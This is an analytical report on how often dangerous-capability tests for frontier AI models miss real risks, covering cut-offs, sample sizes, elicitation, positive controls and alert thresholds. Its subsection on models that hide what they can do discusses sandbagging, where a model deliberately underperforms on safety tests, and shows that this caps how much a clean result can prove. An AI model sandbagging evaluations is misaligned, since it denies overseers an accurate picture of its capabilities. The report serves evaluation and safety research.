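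| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Weapons-acquisition trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |

The cut-off requires a model to beat the experts on 27 of the 33 questions, which is much stricter than parity. If ties were rare, a model exactly as good as the experts should win on about half the questions (16 or 17), as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did. If each question were a coin toss, such a model would reach 27 about once in 6,000 attempts. Anthropic treats the model's answers as a stand-in for those of a novice with AI help, and it describes 17 as "well below the threshold of concern". It also warns that human grading made the results unreliable. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) calls both this cut-off and the one for the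 weapons-acquisition trial absurd.

The cut-off for the four laboratory tests has a different weakness. A model reaches it only by matching humans on every test, which raises the miss rate in the same way as requiring several abilities at once. Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human baseline on designing cloning experiments, working with DNA sequences and understanding laboratory protocols, but it stayed under the cut-off because it was well below the baseline on interpreting figures. A person using the model might be able to read the figures without its help.

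METR's template combines tests the other way round, so a model must score below the cut-off on every test to be cleared. The cut-offs are meant to be well below the scores of both experts and reference models. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, the template lists 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the cut-off would have to be well below 57.4%. The template leaves the cut-offs blank for each developer to fill in.

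Developers may also stop believing the flags that an expert-parity cut-off produces. All of Anthropic's models in the comparison, including Sonnet 3.7, exceeded the expert average on the virology questions, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because real laboratory work is much messier than the test. Anthropic may well have been right to discount the flag. But discarding a cut-off after models pass it has the same effect as raising it, and the developer then needs other evidence to clear the model.

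### Comparing a model with the one before

Anthropic set no clear cut-off for another biology test, which covers creative ways of engineering harmless organisms. It treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence against a dangerous level of ability. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 and Opus 4 scored 0.45. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, expected human experts to score around 0.10.

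Under this rule, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer considers a new model comparable to its predecessor if it scores no more than 0.3 standard deviations higher. Seven increases of that size add up to 2.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the gap between the average harmless model and the average dangerous one in the worked example, yet each model would count as comparable to the one before it. Anthropic recognised this "frog-boiling effect" and refused to treat the result as a strong reason to rule out danger.

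*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds the same weakness in most companies' frameworks, which compare new models more with existing AI systems than with what people could do without AI. Companies can then gradually accept a level of risk they would have rejected if it had arrived all at once.

### The weapons-acquisition trial

The weapons-acquisition trial is closer to the real danger than a set of questions, because it measures how much people improve when they have the model. Few companies run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) surveyed seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, though Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3.

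Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the control group's. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

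Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Ho and Berg couldn't tell where these numbers came from. They also noticed that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even a perfect plan would be an uplift of only 4×, so no model could reach the 5× cut-off. If "raw uplift" means a gain of 80 percentage points, that cut-off would also be impossible to reach, because the group using the model would have to score 105%. The figures make sense if the scale goes above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scale.

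The lower cut-off, 2.8×, corresponds to a score of 70%, so Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of it. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to rule out danger and applied the stricter protections, which its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes as erring on the side of caution.

That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. The scores for the control and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of ±13 percentage points. Even if that margin is the spread among individual participants, which is the most favourable interpretation, the uplift of 2.53× has a standard error of nearly 0.5. A model with a true uplift of 3.3× would then score below 2.8× in roughly one trial in five. This figure covers only the misses that come from sampling a few people. Calculating the rest would require knowing how much uplift in a written plan corresponds to dangerous help in reality. Anthropic says it is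 unsure of this and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It published no miss rate for the trial.

Sonnet 4's results on the long virology tasks show that the cut-off a developer acts on also matters. Its scores of 55% and 64% were in the zone where Anthropic's rule calls for further evaluation, but Anthropic emphasised that the model remained below the 80% needed to rule danger in. Other evidence also supported clearing the model, including that Deloitte's experts found it performed much like Sonnet 3.7, so the decision to clear it may have been correct. But a score below 80% was not enough to clear it under the published rule.

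### What do the scores mean?

Most companies give less detail than Anthropic did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on how well they quantified their capability thresholds, and 8 received 10% or less. Companies typically used a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" without stating how much uplift was meaningful. None stated the probability at which a severe harm becomes unacceptable, which is needed to work out a tolerable miss rate. None received more than 50% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within the company's limits.

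xAI moved backwards. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. The reviewers note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

The review covered only the frameworks, so the cut-offs in Anthropic's system card did not count towards Anthropic's score. The reviewers also did not judge whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a company could earn a good mark for a precise threshold that most dangerous models would never reach.

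Stein-Perlman examined the test reports that accompany models and found a similar gap. OpenAI stated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why this fell short of the capability threshold or which results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI did not say what score would be dangerous. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results with human performance. The miss rate for all of these tests is unknown because no cut-off was published.

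Even a published cut-off can be hard to interpret if the scoring method is unclear. Google DeepMind first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A cut-off of 0.5 would have cleared the model under the first method and flagged it under the second. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. A model that helps a novice little may be very useful to someone who can already do most of the work.

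High cut-offs have a reasonable defence. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argues that current tests exaggerate how useful models are in practice, because they don't require a model to work with long contexts or keep learning, as real projects do. If the commenter is right, a dangerous model would do extremely well on these tests, and a cut-off that looks far too high might miss very few dangerous models.

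The share of dangerous models that a cut-off misses could depend heavily on their average score. Suppose dangerous models' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the cut-off is 80%. If these models average 95%, the cut-off misses about 7% of them. If they average 80%, it misses half, and if they average 70%, it misses 84%. Anthropic's system card doesn't estimate that average for any of its tests, so an outsider can't tell which case applies.

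## Why a dangerous model can pass a test with no failures found

In many tests of dangerous capabilities, testers try repeatedly to get a model to do one particular thing, such as break into a simulated company network. They flag the model if even one attempt succeeds and clear it if none does, so the threshold is as low as it can usefully be. A dangerous model can still pass if the testers make too few attempts or if their attempts don't bring out what the model can do.

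### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model shows the dangerous capability in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. One attempt shows nothing with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* attempts all show nothing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how often a test would miss a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 attempts. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, the test will find no failures 59.4% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100. If the model produces a harmful output once in 100 attempts, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that big.

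Testers don't know *p*, so they have to work backwards from the clean result. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* clean attempts, is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* For 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

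Something a model does only once in 1,000 attempts still matters, because an attacker can also make 1,000 attempts and would then have a 63% chance of at least one success. It matters most when the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually knows whether they got into a system, but someone following instructions for a weapon may not find out that a step was wrong until much later.

The problem is worse for long tasks, because each attempt is expensive and testers make only a few. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, gave recent models an average of five runs at each hacking exercise. The rule of three is too rough for so few runs, but if a model fails all five, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on its success rate. Such a model could still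 succeed nearly half the time.

AISI also ran two longer simulations. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but did not complete the other simulation, "Cooling Tower". A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a 30% success rate fails ten times in a row about 3% of the time, and five times in a row about 17%. The older version's failures would therefore be decent evidence that it was worse if it had made ten attempts, but not if it had made only five.

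### What a clean result is worth

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a developer wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. To estimate that, they need to compare how often dangerous and acceptable models would pass the same test with no failures.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how much a test with no failures lowers the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful outputs at a rate of 0.1%, and an acceptable one at half that rate. With 520 prompts, the dangerous model gives no harmful outputs 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. The developer divides the first figure by the second to get a ratio of 0.77, then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by that ratio. At the regulator's base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and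 the clean result lowers the probability to 3.9%. Even if acceptable models never gave a harmful output, the probability would fall only to 3.0%.

The same 520 prompts are much more useful for more common harms. If a dangerous model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the ratio for a test with no failures is 0.073, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 0.4%. Even one harmful output in 520 would be evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous one should produce about five. This would not apply to a capability that acceptable models lack, where one confirmed success would show that the model is dangerous. The paper therefore partly defends these tests against critics who think they are close to worthless.

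The next table shows how many independent attempts without a failure are needed to reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by various factors, again assuming that an acceptable model has half the failure rate of a dangerous one.

| Dangerous model's rate | Odds cut by 2 | Odds cut by 10 | Odds cut by 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
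| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each time the rate falls tenfold, the number of attempts rises tenfold. At some point the testers run out of money, which sets a limit on how rare a danger they can usefully test for. If they can afford at most *N* attempts, and an acceptable model has a fraction *r* of the dangerous model's rate, the likelihood ratio is roughly e^(−*Np*(1 − *r*)). To cut the odds by a factor *F*, the rate has to be at least about

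*p*<sub>min</sub> = ln *F* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With 100,000 attempts and *r* = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds that the model is dangerous only if the dangerous rate is above 1 in 72,000. Cutting the odds by a factor of 100 requires a dangerous rate above about 1 in 11,000. How large a cut a developer needs depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be. If the dangerous rate is too low for that cut, the developer needs some other kind of evidence to clear the model.

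Nobody knows which real dangers fall below this limit. The paper does not claim that biological weapons do, since the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. The limit also depends on what the testers count. Before Mythos Preview, no model had finished "The Last Ones", so Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed a test that counted only completed attacks. AISI also counted steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 out of 32. Counting partial successes makes *p* larger and the test more informative, although some models that get halfway may never be able to finish.

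### Proving that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent. The tester first chooses a rate *p*₀ at which the capability would matter and assumes that the model reaches it. The tester may conclude that the capability is absent only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. Developers often do the reverse and clear a model after a test finds no failures, unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

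For example, suppose *p*₀ is 1% and "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%. The tester then needs 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. The longer tests have more power, which is the chance of correctly declaring a capability absent. A model with a true rate of 0.25% has a 47% chance of passing the 299-attempt test, but a 79% chance of passing the 628-attempt one.

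Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, in which the tester recalculates the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops as soon as it passes one of two limits set in advance, one for "present" and one for "absent". They find that this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. It can shorten a test like the 628-attempt one, but no stopping rule can clear a model in fewer than 299 attempts and keep to the 5% standard. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would get through 298 attempts without a success slightly more than 5% of the time.

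A developer who tests for many capabilities needs more attempts for each one, because every test adds a chance of wrongly declaring a capability absent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test may be wrong at most 0.5% of the time, so each needs 528 clean attempts instead of 299.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had made too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims. The models may not have had the dangerous capabilities, but the tests could not rule them out. Outsiders often can't check whether a test included enough attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a preliminary review of nine public reports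 on advanced models, in which only one result came with both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials.

### When 520 prompts are worth 153

All these calculations treat the attempts as independent. In practice, test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

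1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how closely the model's responses within a family go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a ρ of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

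This correction is approximate and requires an estimate of ρ, which developers rarely publish. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, proposes a statistical model that directly accounts for the nesting of attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas.

For its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of the prompts. It did not give the total number of such responses, so readers can't calculate from the published figures how often a user would have received one.

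Expert red-teaming is a more extreme case. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has made only one attempt. A second attempt would mean starting over, preferably with a different person.

### What weak elicitation does to the miss rate

So far, *p* has been the rate at which the testers' own attempts succeed. An attacker with better tools or more patience may succeed much more often on the same model, and testers will not discover this by making more weak attempts.

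In the two-curve example, a tester who sets the cut-off using well-elicited scores and then tests new models with less effort can miss more dangerous models, because the reduced effort lowers those models' scores.

| Planned miss rate | After a loss of 0.5 SD | After a loss of 1 SD | After a loss of 2 SD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15.9% | 31% | 50% | 84% |
| 5% | 13% | 26% | 64% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 37% |

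If dangerous models score one standard deviation lower, or 10 percentage points in the original marks, a 5% miss rate rises to about 26%. If harmless models' scores fell by the same amount, the two groups would stay equally far apart, and a tester could lower the cut-off to match, but testers usually don't know the size of the drop. Harmless models' scores may also fall less, since a model without the ability has little for a test to bring out.

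The size of the loss in real tests varies a great deal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured it at AISI on up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On five of the benchmarks they also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. These are the average gains in percentage points:

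| Benchmark | More tokens than usual | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

No single method worked best on every test. Extra tokens barely helped on the medical questions, while ten separate attempts helped greatly. The reverse was true on FrontierMath, although the sample had only 12 problems. If a test for a dangerous capability had the worked example's 10-point spread and a small token budget lowered the score by 12 points, the miss rate would rise from the planned 5% to about 33%.

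Some of these gains would be hard for a real user to obtain. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right, even when the model wasn't told which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. But the methods were deliberately simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

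Hacking tests seem to be especially sensitive to the token budget. Scores on AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises were still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them, The Decoder reports. According to AISI, no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. A tester with a limit of 10 million could have run it a thousand times, seen no successes, and concluded from the rule of three that the success rate was below 0.3%. That conclusion would have been correct at that budget, but it would not have applied to an attacker with a larger one.

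AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. The limit makes models easier to compare, but AISI admits that it understates what they can do. A low limit is therefore reasonable for measuring a trend but a poor choice for concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. With the limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

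McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. A budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's, so the miss rate can rise even when the developer runs the same test.

A model's test results also depend on its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and organises its work, for instance by making it write a plan first. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a set of questions for general AI assistants. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the more capable models would depend less on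 the scaffold.

The 28-point gap is probably the high end. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. One of the scaffolds also had different tools from the other two. But Starace cites a similar gap from an earlier study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

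GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this example to argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. When a model fails a test, the testers might not yet have found the right method, and there is no principled way to tell when they have.

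Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that, for human misuse, testers don't need to find everything a model can do, as long as they find everything an attacker could make it do. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer publishes them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought testers were very likely to fall short of this standard, and the later measurements give that view some support. If a hacking score is still rising at the largest budget the tester tried, the tester has not found out what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

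A flat curve is more reassuring than a rising one, but it doesn't prove that the model can't score higher. HealthBench scores barely moved as the token budget grew, but jumped when McFadyen and colleagues split the tokens among ten separate attempts.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but this doesn't show that they do it unprompted in ordinary safety tests.

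More attempts do not solve this problem, because a model that recognises a test and holds back will hold back every time. Suppose a share *h* of dangerous models behave this way, and the rest show the capability at rate *p*. The chance that a dangerous model passes is then

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The miss rate never falls below *h*, however large *n* becomes. If *h* is 5% and *p* is 0.1%, then 2,995 attempts give a miss rate of about 10% instead of the expected 5%. Ten times as many attempts bring it down to 5%, and further attempts make no difference. With *h* at 5%, a clean result can reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of 20.

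Other causes that spoil every attempt, such as a broken tool or a model that refuses all the questions, have the same effect. The tester has to find and fix the cause, or use a method it doesn't affect. AISI wants anyone who claims that a model lacks a capability to explain why the evaluation was good enough, with evidence that the testers guarded against sandbagging and weak elicitation. It adds that confidence in such a claim should fall as the model's scores approach a danger threshold.

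### Checking the test on a model that should fail it

Evaluators can check whether a test can detect a dangerous capability by running it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. Chemists often check a negative result the same way, by running the test on a sample known to contain the substance.

The control lets the tester estimate the hit rate, but what a clean result means also depends on the false-alarm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates this with two invented red-teaming procedures. Both succeed against 90% of dangerous models, but one succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the other against 85%.

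| | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Succeeds against dangerous models | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds against acceptable models | 10% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 | 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 |
| Probability of danger, starting from 5% | 0.6% | 3.4% |

The second procedure has the same 10% miss rate as the first, but its clean results are far weaker evidence of safety because it succeeds against nearly every model, dangerous or not. Five independent clean results from it would still be weaker evidence than one from the first procedure. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough on its own to recommend a method of attack.

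Without a positive control, the developer doesn't know the test's hit rate. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, a clean result lowers a 5% probability of danger to 0.6% when the hit rate is 90%, but only to 4.5% when the hit rate is 20%. If the hit rate is also 10%, the probability stays at 5%. According to the paper, laboratories routinely construct reference models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because it requires models that the tester knows to be acceptable.

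AISI's results on the simulation "The Last Ones" give a rough idea of how a control would work. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model can attack a small, undefended network on its own, and treats completing the simulation as the sign that it can. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which completed it in 3 of 10, could serve as controls. With three attempts, the test would miss a model as good as Mythos Preview about 6% of the time and one as good as GPT-5.5 about 34% of the time. The tester would need nine attempts to get the second figure below 5%.

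The weaker control is more useful here because a test is most likely to miss models that have only just crossed the capability threshold. Testing only on a very strong control would overstate the hit rate. But with only 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, nine attempts would all fail about half the time. More runs would narrow that range for GPT-5.5, but estimating the hit rate for dangerous models in general would require many different controls.

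Testers also have to run the control under the same conditions as the new model. At 10 million tokens, neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 would have finished the simulation. A tester who ran the controls at that budget would have seen that the test couldn't detect the capability, before relying on it to clear other models.

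## Missing a capability that arrives between tests

Even if a test correctly clears a model, the model may become dangerous before the next test and catch the developer unprepared. Alert thresholds warn of this, but too late if the safety buffer is too small or the tests don't detect that the model is approaching a dangerous level of capability.

### What an alert threshold is for

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first safety framework, it planned to run early-warning evaluations "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". It also promised a safety buffer in the framework to cover the gap between tests. In the current version, from April 2026, Google defines alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The alert should come when such a level "may be reached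 before a critical capability assessment is conducted again".

Where to set an alert threshold therefore depends on how fast a model's abilities are growing and how soon the next assessment is. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's alert thresholds as marginally below the critical levels. A gap that small could be enough for a developer that tests every week, but probably not for one that tests twice a year.

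Google also looks for growth in capabilities between full assessments. After a round of post-training (later training that refines a model's behaviour and skills), it considers the new version's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and it may run lighter early-warning evaluations. It also tries to test models with the scaffolds and computing power that outsiders are likely to use. These checks reduce the growth that the buffer has to cover, but someone still has to estimate how much remains.

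### How large the buffer has to be

Task length is a convenient measure for this estimate. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. Time horizons double every four months, and the developer tests every six. Between two tests, the horizon grows by a factor of

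2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8.

A model that scores just below the alert threshold gets no flag, and its capability may then grow for the full six months before the next test. The alert threshold therefore has to be at most 1/2.8 (about 35%) of the dangerous level, or 14 hours.

METR's January 2026 estimate of growth since 2024 was faster, at one doubling every 89 days. At that rate the horizon grows about 4.1 times between tests, so the alert has to be set at or below 24% of the dangerous level, which is just under 10 hours. The table gives the highest alert that would still come in time, as a share of the dangerous level, before any allowance for error.

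| Time between tests | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 79% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 months | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 24% | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12.5% | 30% |

Whether a higher alert threshold fails depends largely on when the model crosses it. If a model's capability doubles every four months and the alert is set at 50% of the dangerous level, the model takes four months to get from the alert to the dangerous level. If it crosses the alert at a random point between two tests six months apart, there is a one in three chance that the next test is more than four months away and the model reaches the dangerous level before it is flagged. The chance rises to about two in three with the alert at 70%, and to nine in ten at 90%.

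Misjudging the growth rate has a similar effect. A developer who sets the alert at 35%, expecting a doubling every four months, will be too late 27% of the time if doubling actually takes 89 days.

The buffer also has to allow time to respond. If new safeguards take two months to put in place, the buffer has to cover eight months, or two doublings, so the alert level drops to 25% of the dangerous level (10 hours).

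The alert also has to allow for measurement error. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours, which is a standard error of about half a doubling. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance that a model whose true horizon is 10 hours scores below the alert, the alert has to drop by another 0.8 doublings, to about 14% of the dangerous level, or less than 6 hours. A model growing at the expected rate would cross that alert 11 months before it became dangerous.

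The same reasoning applies to percentage scores. In the worked example, harmless models average 40% and dangerous ones 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose a model at the capability threshold would score 60% on average, and each doubling of task length adds 10 points. Six months of growth adds 15 points, so the developer sets the alert at 45%. But a model that will reach the threshold just before the next test has an expected score of 45% today, so it has a 50% chance of scoring below the alert. With a measurement error of 5 points, the developer would need to lower the alert to about 37% to cut this chance to 5%. That is almost the same cut-off that gave a 1% miss rate earlier, and it flags 63% of harmless models.

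Many of those flags would go to models that are far from dangerous, so a developer might prefer to test more often. Monthly tests would reduce the growth between tests from 15 points to 2.5, and the alert threshold could rise to about 49%. It would then flag about 18% of harmless models at each test, although repeated testing gives each model more chances to be flagged by mistake.

All of this assumes steady growth, but growth is especially likely to speed up in one area, AI research. One of Google's critical levels covers models that accelerate this research, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", according to the framework as quoted by Rijo. As a model approaches that level, the doubling time should shorten, so a buffer based on past growth will be too small. For this level, Google may use information about the speed of its own research as well as test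 results, because it reasons that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

### The chance of never noticing

Having no test for an ability is a bigger problem than small errors in a score. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, models this by letting the quality of testing vary with the level of danger. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and defines a test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), at each level *y*. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that the tests covering a tenth of a level have about a 5% chance of detecting a model that has passed that part of the scale.

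Suppose the capability threshold is at level *y*\*, and a model has reached a higher level, *y*. To find the chance that nobody has noticed, divide the distance between them into thin slices of width d*u*. The tests in one slice find nothing with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)d*u*. Multiplying these probabilities together for all the slices gives

P(crossing still undetected) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

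When a model has only just crossed the threshold, the integral is close to zero and the crossing is almost certain to go unnoticed, however good the tests are. The chance of noticing rises as the model moves further past the threshold. If the crossing is still undetected when the model reaches the top of the scale, the paper counts it as missed.

The paper compares a weaker and a stronger set of tests. The following table uses sensitivities of 0.5 and 2, which reproduce the paper's results. The lag is the average distance between the threshold and the level at which the tests detect the crossing, excluding crossings they never detect.

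| Scenario | Weaker tests: missed | Weaker tests: lag | Stronger tests: missed | Stronger tests: lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold at 5, same sensitivity throughout | 8% | 1.6 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Threshold at 5, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Threshold at 5, sensitivity 0.1 up to level 6 and full above it | 12% | 2.2 | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| Threshold at 8, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 82% | 1.0 | 82% | 1.0 |

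Even weak testing can catch most crossings if its sensitivity stays steady. With a sensitivity of 0.5 over the five levels above the threshold, the chance of a miss is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators can't afford to build harder tests, only one of the five levels is still tested at 0.5, and the chance of a miss rises to e^(−0.5 − 0.4), or 41%. If the threshold is at level 8, above the drop, the stronger tests are no better than the weaker ones, because all their extra sensitivity is below the threshold, where it can't help detect the crossing.

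The average lag counts only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, so it can fall even when the tests get worse. When the weaker tests get worse above level 6, the average falls from 1.6 to 1.3 levels because many crossings that would have been detected late are now never detected. A developer should therefore ask for the share of missed crossings alongside the average lag. If AI systems rise one level every four months, a lag of 1.6 levels is more than six months.

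The same formula can show whether an alert threshold will work. Suppose the alert is at level 3 and the danger starts at level 5. The weaker tests fail to raise the alert in time with probability e^(−0.5 × 2), or 37%, while the stronger tests fail only about 2% of the time. To reduce the weaker tests' failure rate to 5%, the alert would have to be six levels below the danger. There are only five levels below level 5, so no alert threshold would be low enough.

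This is a reason to fund tests for levels below the threshold as well as above it, and the paper's simulations support this. If a developer spends its whole budget on dangers close to the current frontier, its estimates fall further and further behind. Spending only on the threshold leaves the developer with no trend to watch, so the crossing comes as a surprise even if the tests catch it. The paper recommends splitting the money between the two.

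It also describes how competition could produce the drop in sensitivity. Developers build good tests early, then cut funding for testing as the commercial rewards grow. The old tests keep working for a while because they were built for levels that models haven't reached. Estimates of danger look accurate until models exceed those levels, which in the simulation happens just past the threshold.

### Is danger a single scale?

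All these percentages depend on ranking every danger on a single scale from mild to severe. This is partly reasonable, because more severe capabilities tend to be harder for AI systems to acquire. But a weapon may require several separate abilities, as in the earlier example with three tests.

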